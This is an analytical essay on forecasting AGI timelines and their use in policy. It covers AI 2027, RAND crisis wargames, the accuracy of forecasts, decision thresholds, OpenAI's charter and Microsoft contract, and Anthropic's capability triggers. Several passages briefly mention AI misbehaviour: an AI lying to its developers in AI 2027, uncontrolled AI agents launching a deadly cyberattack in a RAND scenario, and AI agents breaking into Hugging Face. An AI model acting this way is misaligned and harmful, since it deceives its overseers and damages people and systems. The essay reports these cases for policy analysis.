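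However, the authors are grading their own work. The percentage depends on which measures they include and how they combine them, and they have removed some older predictions from the calculation. Their biggest miss was AI's prominence in public opinion, and they now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey question. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI forecasts, much as others already scrutinize climate models. *AI 2027* would be a good place to start because it makes so many dated claims.

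### What it did for other people

Brundage thought in 2022 that forecasts had already persuaded most of the people they would persuade, but three years later *AI 2027* reached a large new audience. Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the website, and the authors had spoken at Harvard and OpenAI.

The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is probably the US vice president, JD Vance. On May 15, 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). The following week, Douthat interviewed Vance for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025) and mentioned that his previous guest had predicted imminent doom from AI. Vance replied, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

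In the same interview, Vance agreed that he was predicting a relatively slow pace of change, even though he had read AI 2027. He compared AI to cash machines, which he said had changed the work of bank tellers without eliminating it. Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Some supporters of the scenario were pleased that he didn't dismiss a pause. But he may have been open to the idea before he read the scenario, and nothing in the interview suggests that it changed any policy.

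The scenario may be more useful to people who plan for emergencies. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners don't wait to agree on the probability of a war over Taiwan before preparing for one. They choose situations that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and find that preparing for a difficult case often helps with easier ones. A planner can use *AI 2027* in the same way without believing its date. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo suggested that, for people who have no plan and expect to muddle through, his story might be what muddling through looks like. The scenario gives them specific events to respond to, such as the theft of a model or evidence that an AI has been lying to its developers.

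The story could have served this purpose if it had been set in 2035, but it would probably have attracted less attention. The year in the title helped make it news but also made it easy to misread. The *Times* headlined Kokotajlo's interview "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

### When a forecast changes what it predicts

Ord warns that people who name a year can be discredited if it passes uneventfully. This applies especially to *AI 2027* because many media outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. By the authors' medians at publication, AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2027. The January headlines showed that the damage could start before that year began. It could also spread to people who never endorsed the date. Ord fears that if AI comes in the 2030s, those who warned about it may have lost much of their influence by the time they need it. The group's latest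 forecasts make an uneventful 2027 less likely, but far from impossible.

A near date might also speed up the race that *AI 2027* was meant to prevent. One guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* accuses *AI 2027* and another scenario, *Situational Awareness*, of creating the race by describing it. Investors who expect superintelligence in two years have a reason to spend more now, and a government that expects its rival to get there first has a reason to hurry.

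Moore's law shows that a forecast can influence what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in *Electronics* magazine that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. Making a new generation of chips requires machines, materials and software from many companies, which have to start work years in advance. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps that used Moore's rate to set targets for all of them. Moore later described the law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew that it would fall behind if it progressed more slowly. Chips would have improved without the forecast, though nobody knows how much more slowly.

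*AI 2027* has much less power of this kind. Chipmakers needed a common schedule, but an AI company can train its next model without knowing when its rivals will train theirs. Before the scenario appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had predicted AGI within five years, so investors who wanted an early date already had one from people they were more likely to believe. An effect on governments is harder to rule out. Vance was worried about China, but American officials had talked about competing with China over technology for years, and China has not yet reacted as it does in the story. Nobody has measured whether the scenario sped anything up.

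A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If *AI 2027* helped persuade governments to slow AI down, 2027 might pass without the events it describes, and many people would conclude that the forecast had been wrong. Since August, the group has forecast only what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That makes the forecasts clearer, but if a slowdown comes, nobody will be able to check the dates that fall after it.

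## A simulated US cabinet facing a claim that AGI has arrived

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants responded to a fictional crisis as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

In the first turn, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor asked the group what each development meant and what the president should do.

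RAND uses the same format for a series of scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour exercises for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. Each participant represents the interests of an assigned post without imitating anyone who has held it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

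Girven, a RAND researcher who works on the series, describes its goal as preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all in advance. But officials can find out beforehand what information and plans they would need.

### How much time the players thought they had

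Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first developer an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. Participants often suggested investing capital and relaxing energy regulations to speed up American companies, and some options involved giving the companies classified data.

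Suppose one official takes AGI to mean a system that improves itself so fast that no rival can catch up. If a company has such a system, a six-month review of its request is far too slow. Another official takes AGI to mean a system that can do most office work. Rivals will probably match such a system within a year or two, so a six-month review is a reasonable precaution. After hearing the same announcement, the two officials may agree on every fact about the company's system but disagree about the review because they define AGI differently.

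By the second turn, the company said that AGI had arrived, so the date of arrival was no longer the main question. Officials needed to know how long they had between the claim and any serious consequences. A timeline that gives only an arrival date leaves this out, which is one reason RAND separates capability, deployment and effects on society.

Participants would have disagreed about what to do even if they had shared an estimate of the time available. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who emphasized safety more were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. Predd and colleagues also report that participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its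 developer a lasting lead.

Time mattered much less in the Robot Insurgency scenario. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Until then, participants' choices depended mainly on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. A better AGI timeline would have done little to help these officials during the crisis, but a quick way to identify the attacker would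 have been extremely valuable.

### Six groups with the same deadline

Six runs of 10 to 16 people would involve 60 to 96 participants if nobody played twice. But people in the same room influence each other, so the evidence is closer to six independent observations than to 60. The participants were also not a random sample of officials. For Robot Insurgency, RAND invited people whose agencies dealt with AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people its own experts recommended. Of the 50 participants in that scenario, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Unlike real officials, none of them had to face the consequences of their advice.

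Every group in Two Moonshots faced the same 12-month Chinese program, which is a bigger problem for judging the value of timelines. The differences in perceived urgency came from what participants already believed. Someone who already wanted to race China may have chosen a definition of AGI that left little time, rather than deciding to race because time was short. RAND could separate these explanations by randomly telling some groups that China aimed for AGI in 12 months and others that it aimed for five years. Without that comparison, the exercise gives a plausible account of how officials reason but doesn't measure how much a date changes their decisions.

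More runs and participants alone would not solve this. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later scenario about an AI-generated virus, which had ten runs and 119 participants. RAND has now run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. These can reveal more questions that officials will ask, but they can't show what caused the answers unless RAND varies the scenario.

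The choice of scenario may also influence what participants expect afterward. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) criticizes RAND, among others, for comparing AGI to nuclear technology and warning of an arms race. It argues that such stories drive competition even though people doubt whether and when AGI will be feasible. An official who spends two hours responding to a Chinese moonshot may leave thinking one is more likely. Nobody has measured this, but RAND could ask participants for their forecasts before and after playing.

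### How accurate AI forecasts have been

An official who wants to know how much time is left will probably ask a forecaster, but the long-term record of AI forecasts is discouraging. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' predictions, or from earlier ones that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues cite this study in their RAND report, but note that most of the old predictions were informal and had vague targets. The predictions are therefore poor evidence of how well a careful forecaster can answer a precise question.

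Forecasts of AI benchmark scores are precise and can be checked quickly. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked such forecasts for several benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters expected much less progress than occurred, for example on competition mathematics. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated AI's abilities. In a 2026 comparison, Benjamin Todd also found that machine learning researchers forecast more accurately than superforecasters.

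These errors run in opposite directions. The predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's set that had already failed were too early, since a prediction could have failed by then only if its date had passed without the promised AI. Recent benchmark forecasts have mostly been too late. Correcting for the recent mistakes by making every date earlier assumes that AGI forecasts will go wrong in the same way as benchmark forecasts, and the older record is a reason to doubt that. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so even one group using one general approach can err in both directions within two years.

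Descriptions of current AI can go out of date almost as quickly as forecasts. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI still scored well below experts. By September, AI had scored 94 percent on it. They also wrote that AI had limited ability to carry out complex operations on its own in areas such as hacking, but in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They suggested that planners would have to rethink long timelines once AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks. In April, Ryan Greenblatt reported that AI had completed much longer ones, at least where it could easily check its own work. Sarma and colleagues had warned that annual assessments would be too slow if AI transformed the world in the late 2020s.

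They give high robustness ratings to trends in computing power and investment and to the general movement of forecasts toward earlier dates, and low ratings to specific arrival dates and predictions of economic effects. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how well it has predicted anything. A forecaster could therefore tell the officials in Two Moonshots with some confidence how much computing power China could buy for $200 billion, but not whether it would be enough for AGI within 12 months.

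### When a probability is too weak to justify a policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI's effects to be gradual, made a well-known case against basing policy on forecasts of catastrophe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say that forecasters can justify a probability with past cases (as car insurers do), a reliable theory (as astronomers do for asteroids), or only personal judgment. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedents and no established theory, so all estimates of its probability are guesses.

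The guesses also vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds about the risks to humanity. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

A good track record does not settle who is right about very rare events. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 percent. That forecaster could exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take around a trillion forecasts to be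 95 percent sure that the other forecaster would have a better Brier score.

This argument is strong, but it is about very small probabilities, while the dispute over the next few years of AI is about larger ones. If the true probability on each of a set of independent questions is 20 percent, a forecaster who always answers 20 percent will have an average Brier score of 0.16, and one who always answers 50 percent will score 0.25. After about 20 questions, the better forecaster has roughly a 95 percent chance of being ahead. Those questions would have to be about nearer AI milestones, since AGI will arrive only once, and skill at them might not carry over to forecasting AGI, but it is feasible to ask 20 questions, unlike a trillion.

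Narayanan and Kapoor consider milestone forecasts more achievable and meaningful than extinction forecasts, but they object that forecasters often make milestones precise by making them trivial. In 2024, Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that AI would match humans before 2040, but the question defined matching humans by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

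Narayanan and Kapoor are also concerned about legitimacy. They argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that putting a number on such a belief without a clear explanation does not make it less controversial. In Two Moonshots, this objection applies most strongly to participants who wanted to bypass normal government processes because they thought time was short. It applies much less to hiring people who can test the company's claim, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that measures with lower stakes need less justification.

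Hickman (2024), who was working for Metaculus, disagrees in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* and thinks probabilities for rare events can help policymakers and others. One advantage is accountability, because people can check which forecasters have been consistently accurate about AI progress. Hickman treats probabilities as an addition to scenarios and other evidence, so the two sides are closer on questions about milestones than their titles suggest. They remain far apart on extinction, where nobody will ever be able to check whether the forecasters were accurate.

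### The costs of preparing too early and too late

People who worry about an early AGI often argue that it is better to prepare too soon than too late. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, dangerous systems may be in use without safeguards, regulators may respond chaotically, and countries with more coherent strategies may take the lead. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have spent some money sooner than necessary on skilled staff, tests and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

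The other side points out that some preparations have much greater drawbacks than this. Strict rules are easier for large companies to follow than for small ones. Restrictions on open models can leave power with a few AI companies, and limits on current systems can block defensive uses. Governments may give these losses too little weight because they are spread out and hard to see. For example, nobody can count the research that people decided not to do. The argument that it is better to be safe can also justify almost any amount of spending, since a catastrophe is always worse than the next expense.

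These less visible costs can determine whether a policy is worthwhile, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a set of safety rules costs $1 billion to enforce and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AGI came early, but none if it came late. The rules are worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 1/20, or 5 percent. If they also prevent $4 billion of useful innovation regardless of when AGI comes, the total cost is $5 billion and the threshold rises to 25 percent. Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI beyond any human expert within three years at about 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at over 50 percent. Both could support the rules at the 5 percent threshold, but only Kokotajlo could at 25 percent.

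The claim that being late does more harm than being early is a reason to act on a fairly low probability, but it still requires an estimate of that probability. It is also a stronger argument for some preparations than for others. An unneeded testing team can still do other work, but repealing premature rules won't bring back a startup that closed because of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid the calculation by choosing policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers raised a fair challenge, asking whether policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. The rules in the example fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test even at a cost of $1 billion, because they would be wasted if there were no risk, just as fire insurance is wasted on a house that never burns down. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that people who want to restrict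 others' freedom have the burden of proof. People can accept that principle about who should have to justify a policy without knowing how large the risk is.

### Which policies assume a date

RAND's answer to this uncertainty is to sort policies by how much they depend on timing. Here are its main categories, with the assumptions behind them:

| Policy | What it assumes about timing |
| --- | --- |
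| Hiring technical experts, evaluating AI systems, tracking their abilities, international forums | Useful at any date, if there is time to set them up |
| Supporting AI research, computing infrastructure and training | Should continue whatever the date, because stopping and restarting is costly |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | AGI will come early |
| Waiting for job losses before helping workers | AGI will come late, or its effects will be gradual |

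Other groups have been looking for policies of the first kind. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together policymakers, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and outside experts to discuss "no regrets" actions. The participants broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could seriously threaten national security and the economy, even though timelines are uncertain and people dispute what AGI means.

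Sarma and colleagues tie security measures to what AI can do, a principle also behind the capability triggers that some AI companies have adopted. They would start helping workers only once jobs and wages change. But they add that governments must prepare to provide that help in advance, since better unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits take years to legislate and set up.

Suppose a new benefits system takes four years to set up, and job losses come at an even rate once they start. If the losses take 20 years, a government that starts work on the system when the first losses occur will have it ready after a fifth of the affected workers have lost their jobs. If the losses take five years, four-fifths will have lost their jobs by then. In this case the speed of the losses matters more than when they begin, so a forecast of that speed would help a labor ministry more than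 a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers another set of RAND exercises, 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, participants raised the same concern, warning that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The warnings suggest that people who have to respond to sudden job losses soon find that waiting has left them without the tools they need. They are not evidence that severe disruption is likely, since the games were designed around it.

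The first row of the table also needs a qualification, because a policy that is "robust" between 2030 and 2050 can still fail completely if AGI comes next year. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not mature in time if AGI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some heads of AI companies expect. Yet they say in a footnote that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has little operational importance. These statements conflict for a testing center that takes two years to build. If work started now, the center would open in December 2028, a year too late for AGI in 2027 but in time for AGI in 2030.

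### Ranking policies that are all worth having

Suppose a government accepts RAND's list and has money for only one new project. An emergency team could start testing AI systems within months. A university program could train many more government experts, but few would graduate within three years. Both would do some good whenever AGI arrives. The table gives invented benefits for these two options and for a third, strict safety rules, which would do harm if AGI comes late.

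| | AGI within 3 years | AGI later | Expected benefit at a 20% chance of early AGI | At 50% | At 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency testing team | 10 | 6 | 6.8 | 8 | 9.2 |
| University program | 2 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Strict rules now | 14 | −4 | −0.4 | 5 | 10.4 |

The university program is the best choice if the chance of AGI within three years is below about 43 percent, the testing team is best from there to about 71 percent, and the strict rules are best above that. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities therefore favor different projects, although both projects would be on any list of robust policies. The government only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 43 percent, so a range such as 10 to 30 percent would be precise enough.

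The government could choose without estimating a probability by picking the project whose worst result is least bad. That is the testing team, whose benefit is never below 6. But if the chance of early AGI is 20 percent, the testing team's expected benefit is 6.8, when the government could have had 10, so following this rule loses about a third of the available benefit.

The rule also depends on which futures the government considers. If it adds a case in which AGI arrives next month, before the team can start work, the team's worst result falls to zero, and the rule may lead to a different choice. To leave that case out, the government has to judge that it is too unlikely to matter. RAND's advice to look for policies that work across "plausible futures" depends on the same kind of judgment, since deciding what is plausible is a rough way of assigning probabilities.

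RAND's advice on planning for AI crises also assumes a rough date. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, say that national security leaders should be ready to change their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. They point out that officials foresaw many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes. They argue for preparing now because AI could force decisions on the government this decade, or even during this presidential term. Officials who thought this could not happen before 2100 would have more urgent things to do.

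Asteroid planning shows that rough probabilities can be enough to guide decisions. Under the recommended thresholds used in a NASA exercise, planning on the ground starts if an asteroid more than 20 meters across has over a 10 percent chance of hitting Earth within 20 years. Planning for a space mission starts at a 1 percent chance within 50 years if the asteroid is more than 50 meters across. Bigger asteroids do more damage and missions take a long time to prepare, so it makes sense to start planning a mission at a lower probability. Astronomers can calculate these chances far better than anyone can calculate the chance of AGI, but the same reasoning applies to the university program, which has to start years before the government knows whether it will need the graduates.

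If the government can divide its money, a wrong probability does less harm, just as it does when a research field divides its people between preparing for early and late arrival. The government could fund a small testing team and most of the university program, then move money between them as the evidence changes. It would still need a rough probability to decide the starting shares.

### Asking forecasters what a decision would change

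A probability of AGI by some date combines what the technology allows with what governments will do about it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated the problem with asteroids. People would probably try to deflect a large one, which lowers the chance that it will hit Earth, but they would still need to prepare to deflect it. Forecasters can leave human action out of an estimate of the danger from asteroids, but not from AI, because there would be no AI without human action.

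That is why RAND proposes asking conditional questions. Suppose forecasters tell the officials in Two Moonshots that China has a 20 percent chance of reaching AGI within a year. They might mean that the chance is 20 percent whatever the United States does. Or they might think it is 30 percent if Washington starts a crash program, because China would speed up in response, and 10 percent if Washington seeks an agreement, and report 20 percent because they consider the two policies equally likely. The officials would need the separate numbers to learn that starting a crash program instead of seeking an agreement would triple the chance of China reaching AGI within a year.

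Participants argued about several matters that forecasters could turn into questions of this kind. How many months would an American company gain if the government relaxed energy rules or shared classified data? How likely is China to slow down if the United States offers to do so too? If the company's system really is AGI, how long would its lead last with and without government support? The answers would help the president choose between the options, while another estimate of when AGI will arrive would mostly help the president decide how quickly to choose.

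Conditional forecasts also have problems. A government is more likely to start a crash program if its spies report that China is close to AGI. A forecaster who expects this may give a high probability of Chinese success after a crash program, even if the program would make no difference. Officials therefore have to ask what would happen if they chose each policy on the evidence they have now. The government will choose only one policy, so only the forecast for that policy can be checked.

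## Commitments that take effect when a capability arrives

The officials in RAND's exercises had to improvise a response to a claim that AGI had arrived. Some companies have instead decided in advance what they will do when AI reaches a certain level, whenever that happens. If such rules work, nobody needs a timeline, because people can watch the technology and act when it meets the condition. Some rules refer to AGI. Others, called capability triggers, require a specific response when someone finds that an AI system can do a particular thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

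### A pledge that requires a forecast

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it gave as a typical trigger a project with "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years.

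The pledge names no year, but OpenAI has to forecast a rival's progress to tell whether it applies. Erdil gives a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass any human expert before 2029, which would leave every project well short of the trigger. Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50 percent would allow a project to reach it.

Those estimates cover the whole field, whereas the pledge concerns a single project. If AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving within two years and two rivals are equally likely to build it first, each has a 40 percent chance, so neither meets the trigger. If "success" means finishing first, two evenly matched rivals could never meet it, even if AGI were certain to arrive next year. The pledge would then have no effect in a close race, which is the situation OpenAI was worried about. If "success" only means building AGI within two years, both rivals might qualify, and OpenAI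 would have to choose which one to help. OpenAI would also have a stake in its own forecast, since a forecast that met the condition would oblige it to stop competing.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of the company's aims. It omits the promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026). Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This version doesn't require anyone to forecast a rival's chances, but it has no condition an outsider could check. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

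### How an AGI clause turned into a set of dates

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on AGI, and much more money was at stake. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the contract from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and received rights to its "pre-AGI technologies". The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A court would have had trouble applying this definition, because the charter doesn't specify how to count economically valuable work or how much supervision a highly autonomous system may need.

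| Date of terms | How the companies would establish that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | No public test beyond the charter's wording | Microsoft's commercial rights to later technology |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | OpenAI has systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total | Microsoft's commercial rights to later technology |
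| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Revenue payments to Microsoft, exclusive rights and access to research methods |
| April 27, 2026 | No test needed | Nothing |

Someone would still have had to predict future earnings to apply the profit threshold, because it referred to systems able to generate the profits rather than systems that had already generated them. Profit was also the wrong measure, since a price war could keep a general system below $100 billion and a less capable system could pass that figure with enough customers.

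The terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 provided a judge for disputes over whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI and Microsoft needed one because their interests were opposed. OpenAI would have gained from declaring AGI early, since that would end its payments to Microsoft. The agreement also made the verdict less important. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI, and its rights to research methods would end in 2030 at the latest.

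Six months later the companies removed what was left of the clause. In *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft says that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the clause no longer applies. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

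Microsoft and OpenAI had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, but after years of trying to define AGI precisely enough for a contract, they ended up using calendar dates. This is only weak evidence that AGI is too vague to serve as a trigger, because both companies had other reasons to renegotiate and might have dropped the clause even if AGI had been easy to verify. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a cloud deal that Microsoft had hinted it might dispute (Directions on Microsoft, 2026), and the new terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft wanted to build its own leading models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, said the company could not depend on someone else's technology forever (Dellinger, 2026).

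Timelines still mattered to the deal after the April terms set fixed dates. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Someone who expected that to happen at the end of 2028 would think the April terms gave Microsoft two extra years of payments, while someone who expected it at the end of 2040 would think they took away ten.

### Triggers tied to one ability

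AI companies' safety frameworks mostly avoid the term AGI and refer to narrower abilities. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces one threshold from an older version. A model would reach this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to meet one set standard for protecting against misuse and another for protecting the model from theft by criminals and other non-state groups.

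OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "high" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on such frameworks.

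These conditions are much easier to check than the arrival of AGI. Researchers can give novices a laboratory planning task, with and without an AI model, and compare the results, though they still have to decide how much help is significant. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic (2026) says the rewrite reflects what it learned in more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

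### The threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the current one, took effect on July 8, 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the policy's threshold for the automation of AI research, which Anthropic can reach in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

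The older version in ETO AGORA's collection set a different threshold, which would have been met by either a model that could do all the work of one entry-level remote researcher or a "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update to the threshold among recent changes. Someone who correctly predicted AI progress in 2025 could therefore still have been wrong about when Anthropic would reach its threshold, because the company changed it.

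Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports that outsiders review. Zinner's list of these plans does not include the pause that was in the 2023 policy. Anthropic makes more demanding recommendations for the industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

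In its August report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled came out on November 5 (AP, 2026). In a document dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

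The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". There is a good reason to include expected doublings. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is over, and Anthropic admitted on November 2 that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But it means a forecast triggered a rule that was supposed to depend on capabilities, and the public can't check that forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing forecasts of how future models will score.

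A numerical threshold also doesn't set an exact date, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research accurately enough to tell a speedup of 1.97 times from one of 2 times. The resulting error in the date depends on how fast the speedup is growing. If the extra speed (the speedup factor minus one) doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for AI's effect on programmers, going from 1.97 to 2 would take about a week, and going from 1.7 to 2 about two and a half months. Even a large measurement error would then move the trigger by only a few months, though that could still be too much if the safeguards are not ready.

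### Starting before the trigger

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and the trigger gives six months' warning before the danger arrives. A developer that waits for the trigger will spend 12 months unprotected. To avoid this, it has to start 12 months before the trigger, when it can only forecast when the trigger will come:

latest safe start = date of trigger − (time to build − warning)

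If the warning is at least as long as the time to build, the developer can simply wait for the trigger. Here are some other combinations:

| Time to build | Warning | When work has to start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 6 months | At the trigger, or up to 3 months later |
| 8 months | 6 months | 2 months before the trigger |
| 18 months | 6 months | 12 months before |
| 18 months | 12 months | 6 months before |
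| 4 years | 6 months | 3½ years before |

The developer in the third row doesn't need an exact date. Suppose it can start now or wait for its next annual review, and that if it waits, it would start immediately if the trigger came before the review. Assume also that the trigger is equally likely to come in any month within each year. If the trigger comes in the first year, starting now cuts the unprotected period from 12 months to an average of six. If it comes in the second year, waiting for the review leaves an average of six unprotected months, while starting now leaves none. Starting now saves about six months in both cases. If each unprotected month carried $10 million of expected harm, a figure invented for illustration, starting now would avoid about $60 million of expected harm.

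Suppose that starting now wastes $15 million if the trigger turns out to be more than two years away, because the developer could have postponed the work. The developer should start now if the chance of the trigger coming within two years is above 20 percent, the point at which the expected losses from waiting and from starting now are equal (0.2 × 60 = 0.8 × 15). Two forecasters who put the chance at 30 and 70 percent don't need to settle their disagreement, because both would start now. If they put it at 10 and 30 percent, the disagreement is worth settling, because only one of them would start now.

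So the developer still needs a forecast when the response is slow, but a trigger makes the forecast easier. The developer has to predict one defined ability over two years instead of AGI over several decades, and it will soon find out whether it was right.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set on February 19, 2026, to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty program combined by January 1, 2027. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of succeeding, but finished on October 6, after seven and a half months. Better internal testing of this sort is also one of the responses it plans for the automation threshold, which it declared met five weeks later. The work was ready in time because Anthropic had set a date for it as well as a trigger. If Anthropic had waited for the declaration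 and the work had taken just as long, it would have finished in late June 2027.

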